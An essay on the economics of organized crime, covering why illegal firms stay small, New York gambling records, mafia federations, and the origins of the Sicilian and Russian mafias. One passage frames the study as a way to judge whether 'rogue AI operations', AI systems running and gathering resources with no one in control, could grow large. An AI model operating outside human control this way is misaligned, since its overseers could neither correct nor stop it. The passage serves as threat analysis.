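# How some criminal organizations grew very large, and what that implies for rogue AI

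## How large criminal organizations become, and why most stay small

A criminal enterprise is a group that earns its income mainly by breaking the law, whether by trading banned goods, by fraud or by force. Most are small and short-lived. *The paradoxes of organized crime* (Paoli, 2002) describes the usual unit in illegal city markets as a crew: a few people who come together for a job, split up, and regroup when another chance appears. Some enterprises are family businesses, and few survive the arrest of their founder.

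A few criminal groups have lasted much longer or grown much larger than the rest. The Sicilian Mafia dates from the mid-nineteenth century, and the Chinese Triads descend from a brotherhood founded in about 1760. Others have recruited thousands of members or collected payments from nearly every business in a town. Economists can explain fairly well why most criminal enterprises stay small. The exceptions are harder to explain, and it helps to define "large" first.

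### Four measures of size

A criminal group can be considered large because it has many members, earns a lot of revenue, governs a lot of territory or many people, or lasts a long time. A group that is large by one of these measures is often not large by another.

Membership is the most obvious measure of size, but it is hard to decide whom to count. The Sicilian and American Mafias admit members through a ceremony, so in principle there is a boundary between members and everyone else. But these members also have associates, employees and business partners, who may far outnumber them. A drug-exporting partnership that changes with every shipment has no such boundary.

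Revenue can mean the money that passes through a business or the money it keeps. In the 1970s some New York bookmakers had the turnover of a substantial company, handling $1 million a week in illegal bets on sports and horse races. A well-run operation could expect to keep between half a percent and one percent of that, or $5,000 to $10,000 a week, which was the income of a decent small business.

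Territory is measured by how many people have to pay or obey a group, so a group with few members can score high. According to Paoli, almost all companies in the towns and villages of western Sicily and southern Calabria pay the local mafia family, in money or in kind. The richest groups have sometimes done worst on duration. The Colombian exporters of Medellín and Cali supposedly dominated the wholesale cocaine trade for more than a decade from the mid-1980s, yet the Medellín coalition fell apart soon after its leader, Pablo Escobar, died. The Triads are much older, but more aggressive newcomers have shut them out of the most profitable smuggling into the United States.

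The table gives membership for the main cases. The figures are orders of magnitude.

| Group | Members | Date | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicilian Mafia | Roughly 3,000 to 5,000 initiated men, in about 90 families | 1980s and 1990s | Police estimate, improved by defectors; the number of families is firmer |
| American Mafia | About 5,000 initiated men, in 24 families | 1960s | Police estimate; excludes associates |
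| Al Capone's Chicago organization | Several hundred to about 1,000 | Late 1920s | Guess by police and newspapers |
| Largest Russian groups | Roughly 5,000 to 9,000 for the Solntsevskaya group of Moscow | 1990s | Police guess; mixes core members with loose affiliates |
| Medellín and Cali | No meaningful total | 1980s to mid-1990s | Alliances of family firms whose partners kept changing |
| Mexican cartels combined | About 175,000 | 2022 | Estimate from a mathematical model; covers many rival groups |

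Apart from the Mexican estimate, every total here is a police guess or something close to one. Peter Reuter, an economist who has studied illegal markets since the 1970s, wrote in 1985 that even the size of American Mafia families was "a matter of speculation". He also explained why a gang leader might prefer this uncertainty. A rival who cannot tell whether the dominant gang has 100 men or 150 must recruit enough to face 150, and the extra expense may deter him. Japan was long an exception. Before a 1991 law, most groups of the Yakuza, the Japanese mafia, had registered offices and entries in the telephone book.

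Revenue claims deserve even more suspicion. Calderoni (2014), in *Mythical numbers and the proceeds of organized crime*, traced the origins of two famous figures for the yearly income of Italy's mafias. The €150 billion figure began as econometric estimates of the country's whole criminal economy. A parliamentary commission relabelled it as the mafias' turnover, and the European Commission credited it to the Bank of Italy, whose deputy governor had urged extreme caution with such numbers. The €138 billion figure came from a business association that campaigns against extortion and did not explain its method. It included €65 billion from drugs, while most national estimates of drug revenue ranged from €6 billion to €9 billion.

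Calderoni built a replacement from the bottom up. For each of nine criminal activities, in each region, he calculated:

mafia proceeds = illegal revenue × share that mafias could control × strength of mafia presence in the region

The estimate was about €10.7 billion a year for all the Italian mafias together, or 0.7 percent of national income. The Camorra of Naples and the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria each earned more than the better-known Sicilian mafia. The mafias' shares of each market are assumptions (40 to 80 percent for heroin and cocaine, 100 percent for extortion), so the estimate could be well off. But even if mafias had taken all the revenue from all nine activities, the total would have been only about €23 billion, still below the famous figures.

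### Why illegality keeps businesses small

Reuter set out the standard account of why illegal businesses stay small in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, an essay for the National Institute of Justice, the research branch of the US Department of Justice. He asked what happens to a business when its product becomes illegal and everything else stays the same. He claimed that a bookmaking firm or a drug importer will be smaller than it would be if its trade were legal, not that only tiny firms can survive.

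Most criminal organizations may stay small partly because no court will enforce their contracts, such as an agreement to deliver heroin or pay a gambling debt. A dealer who wants to rely on a supplier next year has only the supplier's word and whatever threats he can make himself. This makes long-term commitments risky, and a large firm consists largely of such commitments.

Police can also seize stock, cash and equipment whenever they find them. An owner who puts everything in one efficient plant may lose it all in one raid, so he spreads the work over several places and moves it around. He then loses the savings that make large legal factories cheap to run.

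Employees are a greater danger to the owner of an illegal business than raids, because they know things they can tell the police. Police will usually let a minor figure go in return for a more important one, and everyone in the trade knows this. The owner's natural defense is to tell each worker as little as possible. Reuter describes how a heroin wholesaler might tell the people who dilute the drug to go to a certain cafe every Thursday evening, where they would hear about a transaction only hours before it took place. They might never learn the wholesaler's name.

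Such precautions make supervision clumsy, and the boss still needs a way to keep workers loyal. High wages work but reduce profit. Fear works too, but it also raises wages, because a boss who punishes suspected informers must act on thin evidence. Honest workers then run some risk of a beating for what a colleague did, and they want extra pay for it. Relatives are more trustworthy, but nobody has very many of them. Each new worker is also one more person who might talk, so all the others ask for higher wages. Adding workers therefore gets more expensive as a criminal organization grows, whereas in a legal firm the hundredth employee is often cheaper to manage than the tenth.

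Reuter thought the lack of outside credit might matter most. A bank lends to an airline because it can read audited accounts and, if the loan goes bad, take the planes. An illegal business cannot show audited accounts, because it avoids keeping records and because an auditor who served several such firms would be a valuable informant. The lender also cannot use a court to repossess collateral, and if the owner goes to prison, there may be nobody who admits to owing the debt.

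The problem gets worse when a lender cannot tell careful bookmakers from reckless ones. He charges all of them a rate that covers the average risk. The careful ones find this too expensive and stop borrowing, so the remaining borrowers are riskier and he raises the rate. This repeats until only the most reckless want to borrow.

Without loans, a firm can grow only out of its own profits. How much this slows growth depends on the trade. A heroin importer may double his capital with each successful deal, so five in a row would turn $10,000 into $320,000. The banker of an illegal lottery has thinner margins and must hold a large cash reserve against unlucky days, so his business grows slowly, if at all. It also has limited time to grow, because it tends to end with its founder's arrest, death or retirement. Customers and staff are loyal to particular people, so the founder has little to sell.

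The last obstacle is advertising. A brewer gains a great deal from a national brand, but a drug dealer's brand helps the police trace his business, and he cannot sue anyone who copies it. Customers are loyal to the person who sells to them, and that person can take them elsewhere. Distance makes all these problems worse, because an owner cannot watch an agent in another city or easily punish him.

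Reuter argued that violence can help a gang overcome these obstacles only if the competitors it wants to drive out stay in one place. A man who takes lottery bets on the same corner every day is easy to threaten, but a bookmaker who works by telephone and moves his office every couple of weeks is hard to threaten. Similarly, corruption tends to favor one dominant dealer only where a single police agency controls enforcement.

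### What the New York account books showed

The theory grew out of fieldwork for the National Institute of Justice's *Illegal Gambling in New York* (1982). Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein obtained gambling records that police had seized in raids between 1965 and 1977, and interviewed detectives and informants. They were testing an official belief, dating from US Senate hearings in the early 1950s, that the Mafia monopolized illegal gambling and lived off its enormous profits.

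Bookmaking was a business of small partnerships, which rarely employed as many as five clerks. A 1967 police list contained 58 separate operations, none with more than a tenth of the estimated betting. Gamblers in debt became agents, agents became bookmakers, and bookmakers who ran out of money went back to being agents. At the start of one baseball season, 12 to 15 of the major bookmakers agreed to offer worse odds. They gave up within three weeks because their customers had found bookmakers who kept the old terms. A group that controlled the market would have forced those bookmakers to offer the worse odds too.

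Numbers was a daily lottery in which people bet small sums on up to three digits. The average operator, or "bank", took in about $2 million a year in bets. Reuter and Rubinstein estimated that the owner kept about $52,500 of that after expenses. The largest bank in the study handled $17 million. Banks that belonged to Mafia members or their associates were somewhat bigger than the rest and, as a group, lost money. Territories were mostly open to competition, and a former employee counted four banks at work within two blocks of lower Manhattan. But in parts of Harlem, a newcomer who took bets on somebody else's block risked violence.

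The evidence on loansharking, or illegal lending at high interest, was thinner. Reuter and Rubinstein thought central control unlikely. Most of these lenders took tangible collateral, so they could collect debts without threats.

The records came from businesses that the police had raided, so they could have missed an unusually careful operator. But a hidden monopolist should still have left traces in prices and territories, and there were few. A more serious worry is that New York may be unrepresentative. Each of its five boroughs had its own district attorney, and the city had five Mafia families where other cities had at most one, so a monopoly was harder to build there than almost anywhere else. Reuter wrote the 1985 essay largely to argue that the forces behind the result also applied outside New York.

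Mafia members took part in the bookmaking business mostly as bettors and as lenders, charging interest of 1 to 3 percent a week. Occasionally a bookmaker or a customer also called on them to settle a dispute or scare off a cheat. The courts would not help with these problems, which are not limited to gambling.

### Trading and governing

Besides selling banned products, criminal groups can sell private protection, which means guarding property and enforcing deals for payment in place of the state. There is no sharp line between protection and extortion, where the main danger comes from the person who collects the money. A mafia is a criminal group whose main business is selling or imposing protection in a territory or trade.

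The distinction matters because the largest and most durable criminal groups have mostly either governed or both governed and traded. Paoli makes this point about the Sicilian Mafia (Cosa Nostra), the 'Ndrangheta, the American Mafia, the Triads and the Yakuza. All but the American Mafia are older than modern drug markets, so drug profits cannot have created them. Each claims authority over its members and, where it can, over everybody else in its area. Capone's organization both traded and governed, selling liquor and taking payments from other people's rackets. The Colombian exporters, the clearest case of groups that became very rich mainly by trading, were among the least durable.

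Governing gets round several of Reuter's obstacles. The absence of courts is a handicap for a drug dealer and a source of customers for whoever settles the dealer's disputes. A protection business has little stock to seize and needs little capital. It can also advertise, after a fashion. A reputation for violence does its work precisely because people have heard of it, and Reuter noted that an established gang can let its reputation stand in for some of its soldiers. (The police have heard of it too, which is why he called reputation a two-edged sword.)

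These organizations also have less to pay in wages. Lower-ranking Yakuza have to earn their own living by running ventures that rely on the group's name. They pass a share of the profits up to their bosses, who don't have to manage the ventures. Triad members in Hong Kong work on similar terms.

Members may still talk to the authorities. According to Paoli, mafias guard against this with ritual kinship. A ceremony makes each recruit a brother of the other members for life. His duties to them come before those to his own family, and he may be killed if he betrays them. The bond lets members who have never met trust each other enough to do business. It also limits growth, because such oaths hold only among people with a common culture. And it can fail badly, as it did in the Sicilian Mafia, where more than 430 members had become state witnesses by mid-1996.

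Sworn brotherhood may not be enough to make a criminal organization last. Paoli's five groups all survived, so they don't show how many other sworn brotherhoods failed. Raffaele Cutolo copied the 'Ndrangheta's rules, ranks and rituals for his Nuova Camorra Organizzata, an alliance of Neapolitan gangs, but it dominated the city's underworld for less than ten years.

### One firm or a federation

Nearly all the big criminal organizations are closer to a collection of small groups that share a name and some rules than to a single firm under one management. Membership totals don't show this difference. Paoli counts about ninety families in the 'Ndrangheta and a similar number in the Sicilian Mafia. Japanese police recorded 3,490 Yakuza groups around 1990. Three syndicates had absorbed two thirds of them, but the member groups kept wide freedom in how they did business.

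The Sicilian Mafia Commission shows how such a federation works. Until the late 1950s the island's families coordinated through informal meetings of their most powerful men. Tommaso Buscetta, a mafioso who turned state's witness in 1984, said that at a gathering in Palermo in October 1957, visiting American mafiosi suggested a more regular arrangement. Early the next year the Sicilians set up a commission for the province of Palermo, which had about 46 families. Each seat represented a district of three neighboring families, and the secretary did little more than arrange the meetings.

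The Commission settled quarrels between families and controlled killing. A boss needed its permission to kill a member of another family, and only the Commission could order the murder of a policeman, judge, politician or journalist, because such murders provoked police crackdowns on all the families. It did not run the families' businesses or pay their men. Paoli finds that such bodies, wherever mafias have set them up, exist mainly to limit violence, and therefore publicity.

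The Commission was often too weak even to settle disputes. When one arose over a heroin deal in 1962, its members took sides, and a war followed. In June 1963 a car bomb killed seven police and military officers, the state cracked down, and the Commission dissolved. It came back in 1970. By the early 1980s a faction from the town of Corleone, led by Totò Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, had killed its main rivals and turned the Commission into a central command that mostly endorsed what the two men had already decided. So a federation can become something more like a single organization, though in this case it took many murders.

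Outsiders argued for decades about whether the mafia was a single organization. Paoli, in *Organised Crime in Italy*, recalls that as late as 1983 the sociologist Pino Arlacchi opened a book by stating that the mafia, as people commonly understood the word, did not exist. Scholars of that generation saw individual mafiosi and a shared way of behaving, but no organization. The magistrate Giovanni Falcone used Buscetta's testimony to argue in court that the mafia was one structure, and that its leaders were answerable for murders that only they could authorize. Another senior judge, Corrado Carnevale, held that the families were independent and that there was no collective responsibility. Italy's highest court sided with Falcone in January 1992. Falcone was closer to the truth about killing, but in making money the families were more like the independent groups Carnevale described.

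Reuter's obstacles limit the size of individual firms, so a federation can become very large while each firm in it stays small. To grow this way, a federation needs members who have a reason to stay together and some way to stop fighting each other, and an environment where many such groups can make a living at once.

### The conditions for growth

Five features of those surroundings recur in the histories of the largest groups. The state failed to protect property or enforce agreements, so people paid someone else to do it. Many customers wanted something the law banned, and the ban raised the profit on selling it, especially when the goods had to cross a border. Officials took bribes, gave in to threats or owed their election to the group. Legal businesses and unions found the group's services useful. Recruits arrived faster than arrests and killings removed members. Sicily, Russia, Prohibition-era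 America, Colombia, the American Mafia and Mexico each show some of these features more clearly than others, and places where no large group grew help test whether all five matter.

People now ask the same question about rogue AI operations, in which one or more AI systems keep running and acquiring resources with no person or organization in control of them. They ask because such an operation would also have to cover its costs without courts or ordinary credit. Whether it stayed as small as a New York numbers bank or grew much larger would depend in part on which of these conditions it could meet.

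## Selling protection where the state does not: the Sicilian Mafia

The Sicilian Mafia is the clearest case of a large criminal group that began by guarding property the state left unguarded. It is also unusually well documented, because officials described it town by town in the 1880s and again around 1900, while it was still spreading. At the start of the nineteenth century, the nobility provided protection. Barons had lordship over about three quarters of Sicily's villages, and each kept armed men to guard the fields and police the peasants. Most barons lived in Palermo or Naples and left their estates to large tenants called gabelloti.

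### Guards who had lost their barons

Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812. Over the next fifty years the Bourbon kings, and then the new Italian state, tried to break up the great estates. They ended the rule that eldest sons inherit everything, let creditors seize land for unpaid debts, and sold church and public land. *Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Bandiera, 2002) cites an estimate that the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 to 20,000 between 1812 and 1860.

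The new owners lived in town, as the barons had. The peasants lived there too, because employers hired them by the day in the town market. The countryside was therefore almost empty at night, and cattle were easy to steal. More people also had a reason to steal them, because the population grew by about 400,000 between 1798 and 1861 while harvests stayed roughly the same. Many peasants turned to banditry.

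The police were no match for them. Under the Bourbons, 25 "Companies at Arms" patrolled the countryside, usually with fewer than 350 men for the whole island. The government recruited mostly former bandits, who knew the country and the other bandits but often ended up working with their old colleagues. After unification in 1861, Italy had five separate forces in Sicily that coordinated badly. *Weak States* (Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca, 2020) reports that even in 1892, 15 percent of Sicilian homicides went unsolved, against 8 percent in the rest of the south.

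Many people wanted guards, and the barons' armed men, who had lost their masters, were looking for work and could now sell their services to anybody. Leopoldo Franchetti, a member of parliament who investigated the island in 1876, observed that whoever wanted to use these men now had to deal with them as equals. A parliamentary report of the same year described landowners hiring the most violent bandits they could find, so that one criminal's reputation would keep the others away. A guard known to have committed a murder or two could ask for higher pay.

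These men worked in small, largely separate groups, usually one to a village. When a second group tried to enter a territory, the two fought over it rather than competing on price. A landowner therefore dealt with only one seller at a time.

### Service or racket

The sociologist Diego Gambetta based the best-known account of the Mafia on this history. In *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), he argued that mafiosi sold a real service, private protection, to landowners and businesses that could not get it from the state.

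There is good evidence that customers got something for their money. One estate manager told the anthropologist Anton Blok that rampant cattle theft stopped after he hired a mafioso as a guard. The guard hardly ever inspected the farm and just let people know he was watching over it. In the lemon groves around Palermo, mafiosi also guaranteed contracts. Growers often sold a crop to a broker before it was ripe, and neither could count on a court if the other cheated. Once they had agreed, a lemon on top of the grove's gate showed that the deal was closed and that the Mafia was protecting the fruit.

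The usual objection is that the Mafia created much of the danger it protected people from. A resident of Trapani province complained at the end of the century that mafiosi stole the draft animals and burned the harvests of farmers who refused to pay. *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, by Buonanno, Durante and colleagues, describes agreements between mafiosi and bandits that kept up the threat that made the mafiosi's services worth buying.

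Bandiera thinks both sides are right. Mafiosi earned a violent reputation and some respectability by guarding the property of the upper classes, then used both to extort money from others. Franchetti put much of the blame on the customers. He thought the landowners had the means to destroy what he called the "industry of violence" but put up with the harm it did them because they wanted to use it.

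Another problem with asking whether the Mafia was a service or a racket is that a guard who robs nobody and does exactly what each customer pays him for can still leave all his customers poorer than if he had never existed.

### Ten farms

Bandiera showed this with a mathematical model. For example, suppose ten farms earn 100 each, and thieves take 100 in total, whatever anyone does. If no farm has a guard, each loses 10 on average and keeps 90.

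Now one farmer hires a mafioso. The thieves leave his farm alone and take their 100 from the other nine, who lose about 11 each. Once five farmers have hired a mafioso, the other five lose 20 each. Once nine have, the tenth loses everything.

The tenth farmer will want a guard too. But under the model's assumptions, the Mafia can protect only a fixed 90 percent of all the income from the land. Once every farm has a guard, the thieves no longer have an easy target and go back to taking 10 from each. The farmers then lose as much to thieves as they did at the start, and they also pay for guards.

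They also pay a lot. As long as the tenth farmer has no guard, the other nine lose nothing. If he gets one, they lose 10 each, so together they would pay the Mafia up to 90 to turn him away. He has to offer at least 90 to match them, and he is willing to, because a guard cuts his loss from 100 to 10. Every farmer is in the same position, so each pays 90, loses 10 to thieves, and has nothing left.

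Economists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. The farmers would all be better off if none of them hired a guard, but each has a reason to hire one whatever the others do.

The trap gets worse as more people own the land. In the model, the Mafia's income is

total fees = (number of owners − 1) × total theft

up to a ceiling of everything the thieves leave behind. The table applies this to the same land, which always earns 1,000 in total and always loses 100 to thieves.

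| Owners | Income of each | Fee each pays | Loss of each to thieves | Left to each | Mafia's total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 900 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 900 |

A single landowner pays nothing for protection because he has no neighbor to push the thieves onto. With ten owners, the Mafia already takes all it can, so dividing the land further doesn't get it any more.

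The model also explains why a Mafia that sells real protection might still want some theft to continue. If it stopped all theft, the owners would have no reason to bid against each other, and its income would fall to zero. Bandiera calculated that the Mafia does best by allowing thefts worth exactly one farm's income, which is the 100 in the ten-farm example. It might even commission some of the thefts.

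Real farmers did not hand over everything they earned. The extreme result depends on the strong assumptions that guards only move theft around, that guarding costs the Mafia nothing, and that owners never agree to refuse. The second assumption is close to true if guards deterred thieves mainly by reputation, as Blok's estate manager did. The third is more doubtful when there are only two or three owners, who could probably agree more easily than two hundred. That would be another reason to expect the Mafia to do better where many people owned the land.

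### Why one town and not the next

Weak government cannot by itself explain where the Mafia grew. Every town in Sicily had the same distant rulers, and policing was poor almost everywhere. But in an 1881 parliamentary survey of 70 western towns, Bandiera found no Mafia activity in 31 and very strong activity in 11.

To test whether land ownership explained where the Mafia was strong, Bandiera gave each town a score from 0 (no Mafia) to 3 (very strong), based on the local chief prosecutor's survey response. Favara scored 3 because its prosecutor wrote that "the mafia rules as a king". She used the mayors' responses to determine whether most of the land was in large estates or in small and medium holdings.

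Towns with divided land scored about 0.7 points higher. The Mafia was clearly active in 28 of those 55 towns, but in only 3 of the 15 towns with large estates. The gap in scores stayed about the same when she compared towns within the same province, and shrank to 0.6 points when she allowed for vineyards, which were worth more than grain and needed more guarding.

This supports the model, but not very strongly. Land division on its own accounted for only 6 percent of the variation between towns. Bandiera also had no measure of how many bandits were active in each place or how many owners lived elsewhere.

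### Lemons and sulfur

Another possibility is that the Mafia went where there was most to steal. In the nineteenth century two Sicilian exports suddenly became very valuable, one of which was lemons. The British navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795, and foreign demand kept growing after the Napoleonic Wars. Juice exports from the port of Messina rose from 740 barrels in 1837 to more than 20,000 in 1850. The historian John Dickie puts the profit on a hectare of citrus at more than 60 times the average for the rest of the island.

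A lemon grove was also easy to rob or ruin. The trees took years to bear fruit and needed watering every week, and a thief could strip a few hundred ripe lemons in one night.

The same national inquiry asked local judges to name the most common crimes in their districts and the causes. In 51 of the 143 towns with usable answers, the judge named the Mafia. Citrus-growing towns were about 20 percentage points more likely to be among those 51 than similar towns that grew other crops.

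Lemon towns might have differed in other ways that attracted the Mafia. Frost can be used to check this. It kills lemon blossoms within minutes, so the length of the frost-free season affects whether a town can grow lemons, but it should otherwise have little to do with crime. Using only the differences in lemon growing that frost can explain, the estimated effect rises to about 54 points. That may be too high, since mild coastal towns and cold mountain towns also differ in other ways.

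The judges' answers also fit Franchetti's account better than Bandiera's model. They show the Mafia was more common, by about 24 points, where mayors reported that the laws against feudal estates had succeeded in spreading ownership, but how finely the land was divided had no clear effect. The reforms may have mattered more because the barons' guards became available for hire than because neighbors bid against each other for protection.

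The other export was sulfur, which British and French factories needed to make acids and other chemicals. In 1893 Sicily produced 83 percent of the world's supply. Buonanno and colleagues describe mines in which each man had to guard his own ore. Miners usually got paid once a week, and the ore from one day's digging was worth two or three times a day's wage. Boys aged 10 to 15 helped carry and protect the ore, and grew up settling disputes by force. In 1883 the authorities discovered a secret brotherhood at Favara with more than 500 members. A court later convicted 107 men, 72 of whom worked in sulfur.

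To see whether Favara was typical, Buonanno and colleagues compared the number of mines in each town with a map of the Mafia that a police inspector, Antonino Cutrera, published in 1900. Cutrera had rated 285 of the towns in their data on a scale that also ran from 0 to 3. Towns with seven more mines, a typical difference between towns, scored about 0.2 points higher on average.

The effect was slightly smaller but still clear among towns in the same administrative department. Because these towns shared courts and police, this comparison is the most direct evidence that something besides weak government mattered. Sulfur towns also had not grown faster than other towns in the two centuries before the boom, which makes it less likely that they had always been different.

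The sulfur study found no support for either of the other explanations. The Mafia was no more common where land was good for citrus or divided into small holdings. Buonanno and colleagues also think earlier researchers misread the 1880s inquiry, because its judges were describing whole districts, not single towns. This criticism is fair, but their own test may be too strict to detect an effect from lemons. If lemons grew along whole stretches of coast, comparing towns within one department would hide much of any effect they had.

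### The drought of 1893

By 1885 the Mafia was well established in and around Palermo and in some mining towns. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it spread widely through the rest of the countryside later, when landowners wanted protection from their own workers.

The Peasant Fasci were leagues of farm laborers and small tenants, and part of Italy's first mass socialist movement. They had no connection with the later Fascists. The leagues wanted higher wages, longer leases, land, and lower taxes on food. The movement grew rapidly in 1893, when a severe spring drought cut the harvest by almost half in some districts. By the end of the year, the leagues had hundreds of thousands of members.

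Landowners asked the government to send in the army, but the prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, did little at first. The landowners turned to the rural guards, many of whom were mafiosi. In January 1893 mafiosi began shooting at a peasant rally in Caltavuturo. Soldiers then fired into the crowd, and 11 peasants died. In two other towns, guards shot at demonstrators from bell towers above the main squares. The government banned the Fasci in January 1894 and arrested their leaders.

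Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to know how much the Mafia grew because of this conflict. Comparing towns that had a peasant league with towns that did not would have hidden much of the effect, because the Mafia kept leagues from forming where it was already strong.

The researchers used the drought instead, because rainfall in the spring of 1893 was a matter of luck and strongly affected where peasants organized. A badly dry town was about 35 percentage points more likely to have a league than a town with fairly good rain. The researchers then checked whether dry towns also had more Mafia on Cutrera's map seven years later.

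Across 245 towns, having a league raised a town's Mafia score by about 1.5 points out of 3. The simple comparison gives an increase of only about 0.4 points.

Two checks make it less likely that dry towns had more Mafia for some other reason, such as poverty. Rainfall in the ten years before 1892 did not reliably predict either the leagues or the Mafia, and the dry towns looked much like the others on 20 measures from before 1893, including health, taxes and crops. Two measures came close to showing a difference, and one of them was the strength of the Mafia in 1885. The link between rain and leagues is also somewhat weak once all the controls are included, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain and could easily be 1 point or 2.

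### Whether the explanations add up

Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the Mafia's strength in 1900 by calculating how far the average score would fall without it. The peasant leagues accounted for up to 38 percent. The Mafia's earlier strength accounted for 10 percent, sulfur for 7 percent and citrus for 2 percent.

These figures describe the Mafia in 1900, after it had spread far beyond the groves of Palermo. Lemons could have done a great deal to start it thirty years earlier and still explain little about where it was by then. The sulfur and lemon explanations are also compatible, because the two goods mostly came from different places. The explanations do conflict over land division, which has the weakest evidence of the four.

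The explanations mostly complement each other, because in each case somebody had property or power to defend and could not rely on the state to defend it. The weak state was the background condition, and local wealth and conflict determined which towns had customers for the Mafia.

Government also varied a little within Sicily, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that peasant leagues led to less Mafia growth in towns with more soldiers on police duty or faster courts. Their estimates imply that a league raised the Mafia score by about 2.3 points where the local court finished 20 percent of its civil cases within the year, and by about 1 point where it finished 60 percent. These estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with landowners turning to the Mafia because they had no better option.

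The Mafia apparently did not need an existing foothold to expand. The drought had about the same effect whether or not the Mafia was already strong in the town or its neighbors. Local guards and thugs could fill the role wherever landowners wanted them. A federation of small groups may have been able to spread so quickly because no central leadership had to recruit, finance or manage a branch in each new town.

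### What the Mafia did to its towns

The drought also gave Acemoglu and colleagues a way to measure what the Mafia did to a town once it had arrived. They compared towns that had more Mafia in 1900 because of the drought with towns that had less. A one-point rise in the Mafia score, from little presence to significant presence, had large effects:

- Literacy in 1921 was about 10 percentage points lower. On average, 48 percent of people could read.
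- Infant mortality in about 1909 was about 5 points higher. The average was 16 percent.
- Votes in the 1909 parliamentary election were much more concentrated on one candidate. The measure is an index that equals 1 when one candidate gets every vote and 0.5 when two candidates split them evenly. It rose by about 0.3.

The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The average town already scored 0.78 on the vote index, so a rise of 0.3 would take it past the maximum. The results also depend entirely on the drought method. In a simple comparison, towns with more Mafia were about as literate as the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is because the Mafia preferred towns with better prospects, and they show that the Mafia was more common in towns whose other characteristics predicted higher literacy.

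Part of the damage probably came through local government. Towns where the Mafia was more present spent about as much in total as other towns, but spent less of it on things like roads and schools. They also had fewer notaries, whom people needed for contracts and property transfers. Politicians who faced little competition had less reason to improve any of this, and some owed their seats to mafiosi who frightened voters or stuffed ballot boxes. So the Mafia helped preserve the weak government that had created demand for its protection.

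The Mafia may also have preserved the old style of farming. Bandiera notes that mafiosi used their profits to rent and buy land but did not modernize it. Modernizing would have required workers to live on the land all year, which would have reduced owners' need for guards.

The effects faded over time, though not completely. By 1981 the difference in literacy was too small to measure reliably, but in the 1970s and 1980s votes were still more concentrated in the towns where the Mafia had been strong in 1900.

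### Mori's campaign and the return after 1943

The Fascist government was the first to weaken the Mafia seriously. In 1925 Benito Mussolini made Cesare Mori prefect of Palermo, the government's chief official in the province. Mori's police arrested thousands of people. In January 1926 they besieged the mountain town of Gangi, a refuge for bandits, until the men hiding there surrendered.

The dictatorship also took away some of the Mafia's customers. It banned the socialist parties and independent unions, so landowners no longer had to pay the Mafia to fight them. That makes it hard to tell how much of the Mafia's decline was due to the arrests.

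The Mafia survived all the same. When Allied troops invaded in July 1943, the Fascist state in Sicily collapsed, and former members used the disorder to rebuild. (After the war they also found a political ally in the Christian Democrats, Italy's new ruling party.)

The Mafia recovered slowly and unevenly. Acemoglu and colleagues compared Cutrera's map with a 1987 police list of Mafia strongholds and found only a loose match, perhaps because Mori's campaign had hit some places harder than others. The old Mafia towns also showed no clear concentration of votes in the first elections after the war. That concentration became visible again only in 1958, fifteen years after the invasion.

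## Private property without working courts: Russia and Georgia after the Soviet Union

Demand for private protection built up over half a century in Sicily but appeared within about five years in Russia. The Soviet government let people open small private businesses, called cooperatives, in the late 1980s, and after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia sold off most of its state enterprises. The country soon had many private owners who made contracts and had disputes over them, but its police and courts had developed in an economy with almost no private business.

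Mafias have also emerged after this kind of reform elsewhere. *From Wild West to the Godfather* (Anderson and Bandiera) points out that the Yakuza rose when Japan abolished feudalism in the late nineteenth century, and again after 1945, when the Allied occupation redistributed land and dismantled the police.

### Why businesses needed protection

Gangs began extorting money from the cooperatives in 1987 and 1988. *Who Is Strong When the State Is Weak* (Volkov 1998) cites expert estimates that only one victim in four went to the police, one racketeer in six faced charges, and one in eleven went to prison, for three years at most. Many owners avoided the police because their starting capital came from illegal trading in Soviet times. The police often disapproved of private business and saw no reason to protect it.

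The state was still active, though. Frye and Zhuravskaya surveyed 230 small shops in Moscow, Smolensk and Ulyanovsk in 1996 for *Rackets, Regulation and the Rule of Law*. Inspectors visited the average shop 18 times a year, twice as often as in Warsaw, and 83 percent of shopkeepers had paid a fine in the past year. Many shops hid part of their sales to escape taxes and rules. Russian courts could not enforce a contract that broke the law, so extortionists knew that the hidden part of the business had no legal protection.

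The survey results fit this account. Each extra permit a shop had needed to open was associated with a 2-percentage-point rise in the chance of recent contact with a protection racket. Shopkeepers who had needed a court in the past two years but decided not to use one were 22 percentage points more likely to have had such contact than other shopkeepers in the same city. These are only correlations, and a shopkeeper already protected by a racket may have seen less reason to go to court. Still, they suggest that excessive regulation, as well as weak policing, can create customers for a mafia.

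The men who met this demand already knew how to fight and trusted each other. In St. Petersburg, where Volkov did much of his research, students from the provincial town of Tambov founded the most powerful gang. Other gangs grew out of sports clubs for boxers, wrestlers and weightlifters. Cuts and reorganization also pushed officers out of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and some of them entered the same business.

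### How a roof worked

Russians called a business's protector its *krysha*, or roof. In *The Russian Mafia*, Varese studied how businesses looked for one in Perm, an industrial city in the Urals, where he interviewed kiosk owners and other businesspeople between 1994 and 1999. They wanted help against hooligans, competitors, creditors and dishonest employees, as well as policemen and tax inspectors. Reliable roofs were hard to find, because some were bogus and others robbed their own clients.

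Volkov describes how the relationship between gangs and businesses developed, using the gangs' own words for its stages. At first a gang would "get" money from a business, which meant that a few men visited a trader and demanded regular cash for keeping other gangs away.

Later the gang might "control" the business. It installed its own bookkeeper or auditor, who reported what the firm bought and sold, and at what prices. The gang then vouched for the firm in important deals, collected its debts, and got officials to issue it permits or inspect a competitor. In return, it usually took 20 to 30 percent of the profit.

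Finally, the gang could "hold a share" in the firm. It invested its own money, placed a representative on the board, and claimed up to half of the profit, so it had a reason to care whether the firm did well.

Debt collection had a separate price, usually half the debt. A supplier owed $100,000 could hope to receive $50,000.

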